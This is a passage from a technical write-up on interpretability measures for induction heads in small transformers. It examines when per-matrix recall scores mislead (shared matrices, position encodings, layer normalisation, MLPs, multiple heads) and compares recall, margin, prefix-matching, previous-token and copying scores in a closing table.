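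There appears to be no published test of how well recall scores for individual matrices work as forecasts. *Birth of a Transformer* reports an early rise in $W_O^2$ recall, but its runs had no rule for when a rise should count as a warning. The study's code is public and its model is small, so a test would take little compute. A researcher could train 30 seeds with the same settings, count $W_O^2$ recall above 50 per cent as a warning, and define the event to be forecast as reaching 90 per cent in-context accuracy. The natural baseline for comparison is the loss on trigger outputs.

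The blocked runs, in which no induction head can form, would need careful design. If a trigger's output changed at every occurrence, the context would contain nothing to copy and $W_O^2$ would probably learn nothing, which would make the test too easy for a recall alarm. A harder test would use a language that makes some characters unusually common in each sequence without fixing what follows them. Copying from an even mixture of the context would then improve the predictions, so $W_O^2$ could learn all its associations without an induction head. An alarm based on $W_O^2$ alone would probably be false in every such run. Requiring $W_K^2$ recall to rise as well might prevent this, though the alarm would come later.

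## Where recall scores stop being well defined

Using recall scores as an alarm in an ordinary language model would require guessing the target associations, and a wrong guess can give a low score to a matrix that works well. This risk exists even in small models, where a matrix's function can change during training or depend on details of the architecture.

### When two matrices share a job

In *Birth of a Transformer*, the recall scores for $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ became slightly worse late in a run with three random triggers per sequence, although the model had already learned the task. The feed-forward matrix $W_F$ comes after the second attention layer, so its input includes what $W_O^2$ adds to the residual stream. Bietti and colleagues suggest that $W_F$ begins to use this signal, particularly to detect whether a character is a trigger in the current sequence. The target assumed for $W_F$,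 which links only the current character to the next one, would then no longer describe what the matrix does.

If the two matrices work together, the recall of $W_O^2$ covers only part of the prediction. When the second layer retrieves character $j$, the total effect on the logit of character $k$ is

$$w_U(k)^\top (I+W_F)\,W_O^2W_V^2\,w_E(j).$$

Suppose there are only two characters, a and b. Retrieving a makes $W_O^2$ add 1 to a's logit, which is correct. Retrieving b makes it add 1 to a's logit and only 0.8 to b's, which wrongly favors a, so the recall of $W_O^2$ is 1/2. Now suppose that for each unit of b's output vector, $W_F$ subtracts 1.25 from a's logit and adds 0.25 to b's. Retrieving b then adds a total of 0 to a's logit and 1 to b's. The model is now right for both characters, but the recall of $W_O^2$ is still 1/2.

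A formula from Wang and Sato shows why the two matrices might come into conflict. When both attention matrices are strong, the logit of character $v$ after character $q$ is approximately

$$\xi_v\approx\log\pi_b(v\mid q)+\tau_3\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'}f(v')},$$

where $f(v)$ counts how often $v$ has followed $q$ in the context and $\tau_3$ is the strength of the associations in $W_O^2$. The formula leaves out a small correction for sequences that begin with $q$. After a trigger, the fraction is 1 for the correct output and 0 for everything else. If the correct output has a Shakespeare probability of 0.001 and the most common successor has 0.3, the model is right only if $\tau_3$ exceeds $\ln 300$, or about 5.7. Training can strengthen $W_O^2$ or change $W_F$. A change to $W_F$ may improve the predictions while moving it further from the Shakespeare frequencies, which the divergence measure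 counts as a decline.

Fixed triggers cause a related problem. Bietti and colleagues point out that $W_F$ can then leave out the triggers, since $W_O^2$ handles them. But their divergence formula averages over all 65 characters, so it penalises $W_F$ for the omission. Averaging only over the non-trigger characters would avoid this.

The late decline doesn't cast much doubt on the early rise in $W_O^2$ recall, because it was slight and came after the model had learned the task. But it does mean that falling recall is poor evidence that a model is losing its induction head. Computing recall for $(I+W_F)W_O^2$ at the same checkpoints would test whether $W_O^2$ shares its function with $W_F$. If it does, that score would stay high while the score for $W_O^2$ alone fell.

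First-layer heads can also change roles during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports an experiment that cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output but left their connection to the second layer intact. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had helped reduce the loss directly. A recall test based only on their final role would miss whatever associations they used to do this.

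### How the position code changes the target

With absolute positions, the links in $W_K^1$ weaken roughly as $1/t$, as described earlier. In the relative version that Wang and Sato trained, the query contains only the current token's embedding, and the key contains the earlier token's embedding and a vector $r_{s-t}$ for its distance from the query. The target $\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top$ therefore becomes

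$$W_K^1=\sum_{k\in Q}w_E(k)\,r_{-1}^\top .$$

With the query on the left, as here, the recall scores for the absolute and relative versions are

$$R_{\text{abs}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbf 1\Big\{\arg\max_{t'}\,p_t^\top W p_{t'}=t-1\Big\},$$

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac1{|Q|}\sum_{k\in Q}\mathbf 1\Big\{\arg\max_{i}\,w_E(k)^\top W r_i=-1\Big\}.$$

The first score measures whether each position selects the one before it, and the second measures whether each character selects the vector for "one position back". In the relative version, the strength of a character's link is proportional to $\sum_t \Pr(t_q=t-1)/t$, a sum over all positions, so the link doesn't weaken late in the sequence.

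The relative target also has a flaw that doesn't show in Wang and Sato's experiments. They define $Q$ as the set of possible triggers. But when B follows trigger A, B's position must attend one step back, so the query contains B and $Q$ should include every possible output. In their experiments any character could be a trigger, so the sets of triggers and outputs were the same. With two fixed triggers and 65 possible outputs, the formula would test only two characters, and recall could be 100 per cent even if the head failed on the other 63.

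Wang and Sato also saw the relative model's first-layer head sometimes attend to the current token itself. According to their proof, this happens because training also links characters to $r_0$, the vector for distance zero. The recall score is unaffected as long as $r_{-1}$ scores higher than $r_0$. But if the two scores are 5 and 4.5, the preceding token gets only about 1.6 times as much attention as the current one, which dilutes the record of the preceding token. The recall score also covers only characters from training. Wang and Sato note that the relative mechanism fails on unfamiliar tokens, whereas a head that uses only absolute positions can still attend to the preceding token.

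They then trained both versions on 128-token sequences and tested them on 256-token ones:

| Position code | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 | Score, first 128 positions | Score, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.951 | 0.934 |

The text introduces the score as memory recall, but the caption calls it an attention score, so it is unclear which was measured. The numbers fit recall better. Later positions can't affect attention at earlier ones, so if the absolute model's attention averaged 0.546 over the first 128 positions, it should average at least half that, or 0.27, over all 256. The model scored only 0.198. Recall could fall that far because the 128 new position vectors would also compete with the correct answers for early positions.

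The absolute model lost 35 percentage points of recall but only 3.5 points of accuracy. It needs a record from just one earlier occurrence of a trigger, so many of the target associations make little difference to its predictions. A fall in recall over all positions can therefore greatly overstate the damage to accuracy.

The choice of candidates can matter even more. Wang and Sato describe a three-layer transformer that they constructed without training and that receives no position vectors. Its first layer computes each position's number, and its second layer gives position $i$ a score of $Ci$ for every query. Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the one immediately before it always scores highest and, with $C=5$, gets over 99 per cent of the attention. But if a recall test included all 256 positions as candidates, position 256 would always score highest, and recall would be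 zero for a head that works perfectly. Limiting the candidates to earlier positions, as the model does, would fix this.

Rotary encoding, a popular method that rotates queries and keys according to their positions, would require a different test. It has no separate vector for "one position back", so the investigator would have to compare the attention scores the same tokens get at different distances.

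### Trained embeddings, normalisation and feed-forward layers

Bietti and colleagues trained a fuller two-layer model to check whether the recall curves depended on the simplified architecture. This model had layer normalisation before each block and an MLP (a feed-forward network with a nonlinear step) in place of $W_F$, and they trained all its parameters, including the embeddings. Its loss, in-context accuracy and recall scores followed curves similar to those of the simplified model.

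This is good evidence that recall doesn't depend on frozen embeddings, provided the investigator uses embeddings from the same checkpoint as the matrix. Combining matrices and embeddings from different checkpoints can show which caused a change in the score.

Layer normalisation could make the score misleading. In the simplified form that Bietti and colleagues analyse, it divides each vector by its length. Dividing the query by its length leaves the order of the keys unchanged, but dividing the keys by theirs can change the order, because their lengths can differ. Suppose the correct key scores 1.0 and an incorrect key scores 0.9 before normalisation, and their residual streams have lengths of 2 and 1.5. After normalisation, the correct key scores 0.5 and the incorrect key 0.6. Recall computed from unnormalised vectors would count this association as correct, but the model would attend more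 to the wrong position.

An MLP can also store associations that no single input vector will reveal. A matrix must treat the sum of two vectors as the sum of its responses to each. An MLP unit can respond only to the combination, for example to a country together with the relation "capital of". Suppose a unit computes

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{(u_1+u_2)^\top x}{\sqrt2}-0.8\right),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal vectors of length one. Either vector alone gives 0.71 before the subtraction, so the unit's output is zero. Their sum, scaled to length one, gives 1, so the output is 0.2. A recall test that tried one embedding at a time would find nothing.

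The fuller model is a limited test of this problem. Its MLP came after the second attention layer, so it could not alter the records of preceding tokens before that layer read them. In deeper models, MLPs between the two heads can alter those records, and embeddings alone may not be the right test vectors. The experiment also used the same synthetic task, so the researchers already knew what to look for.

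### Separate query and key matrices

Because only the product of the query and key matrices affects attention, scoring either one alone can give the wrong answer in both directions. With two tokens that should each match themselves, let

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $W_Q=W_K=P$, each matrix swaps the two tokens and has a recall of zero, but the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the identity, so the head matches both tokens correctly. If $W_K$ is the identity and $W_Q=P$, the key matrix has perfect recall, but the head matches both tokens wrongly. Recall therefore needs to be computed on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and on $W_OW_V$ for the value and output matrices.

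Bietti and colleagues show how training could store associations in such a product. They start with random matrices and add to each the kind of terms that one gradient step would produce. The product then scores about 1 for every stored pair, and the learned part of each matrix contributes half of that score. One matrix turns the input into a code that depends on the second matrix's random starting values, and the second matrix turns that code into the output. The code has only as many dimensions as the head, often far fewer than the residual stream, so a small head makes more errors when it has many pairs to store.

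The product can also help an investigator find the target. Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with separate query and key matrices to match items with labels. They computed the attention score for every pairing of token vectors, position vectors and the first head's versions of both. The results formed blocks of 32 by 32 scores, four for the first layer and 16 for the second. In one first-layer block, a line stood out just below the diagonal, where each position attends to the one before. In one second-layer block, the diagonal itself stood out, where the current token matches the first head's version of the same token.

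This method comes closest to computing recall without a target chosen in advance, but searching many blocks makes lucky matches more likely. A 32-token block has about a 1.7 per cent probability of getting at least four diagonal entries right by chance. If the 20 blocks are independent, the probability that at least one does so is roughly 30 per cent. An investigator could guard against this by choosing the block on one set of training runs and testing it on others. The method also requires that the residual stream contain only vectors the investigator can list, which was true here partly because the model had no feed-forward layers.

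### When several heads do the work

When Bietti and colleagues gave their two-layer model four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the attending to previous tokens, but the induction behaviour was spread across the second-layer heads. This means no single second-layer matrix has to hold the whole target. If each head matched a different quarter of the 65 characters, each would have a recall of about 25 per cent, even though the layer as a whole matched every character.

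Counting an association as stored if any head stores it would solve that problem but create two others. With four heads, the chance level would rise from 1.5 to 6 per cent. Combined recall could also reach 100 per cent for both matching and copying even though no single head could complete the pattern, because one head might match the right token without copying it while another copied perfectly but attended to the wrong place. A better test would apply the patching described earlier to the whole second layer and measure whether its combined output raises the right logit. Bietti and colleagues recommend interventions of this general kind to find what each head does. They also warn that the same job can appear in different heads in different runs, so a list of heads from one run may not apply to the next.

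The heads responsible can also change within a run, as Xu found in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Some early induction heads became attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token, and removing them no longer harmed copying. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. Copying still depended on these heads, but they no longer passed the attention test for induction, so a researcher relying on that test would have missed them.

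A fall in a head's score late in training is ambiguous. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Howe reports that the highest prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion training tokens, and describes this as a partial loss of induction. That may be right, but the score would also fall if induction became spread across several heads. Measuring how well the model copies at the same checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

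### Choosing a measure

In an unfamiliar model, attention scores are a better starting point than recall because they can suggest which heads to examine and what those heads might store. Recall and margins can then help find the weak part, if the investigator can write down suitable test vectors. The investigator must still remove or replace that part to confirm that the model uses it.

| Measure | What it requires | What it can locate | How it fails |
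|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Target pairs, current embeddings, and the matrix or product that stores them | A part that lacks the right associations, even when the rest of the mechanism doesn't work | Wrong or incomplete target; associations spread over several heads; no information about strength |
| Margin | The same as recall | Weak associations within a part | The same target problems; the effect of a given margin depends on the rest of the network |
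| Prefix matching | Attention patterns on repeated random tokens | Heads that attend to the token the pattern predicts | Can't tell a weak first layer from a weak second one; ignores the head's output |
| Previous-token score | Attention patterns on random tokens | Heads that could supply records of preceding tokens | Also rises when the preceding token is useful for another reason; misses mechanisms that don't need these records |
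| Copying score | Head outputs on repeated tokens, and the unembedding | Heads that directly raise the correct token's logit | Stays low while attention is spread out, even if the output matrix is ready; misses effects through later layers |
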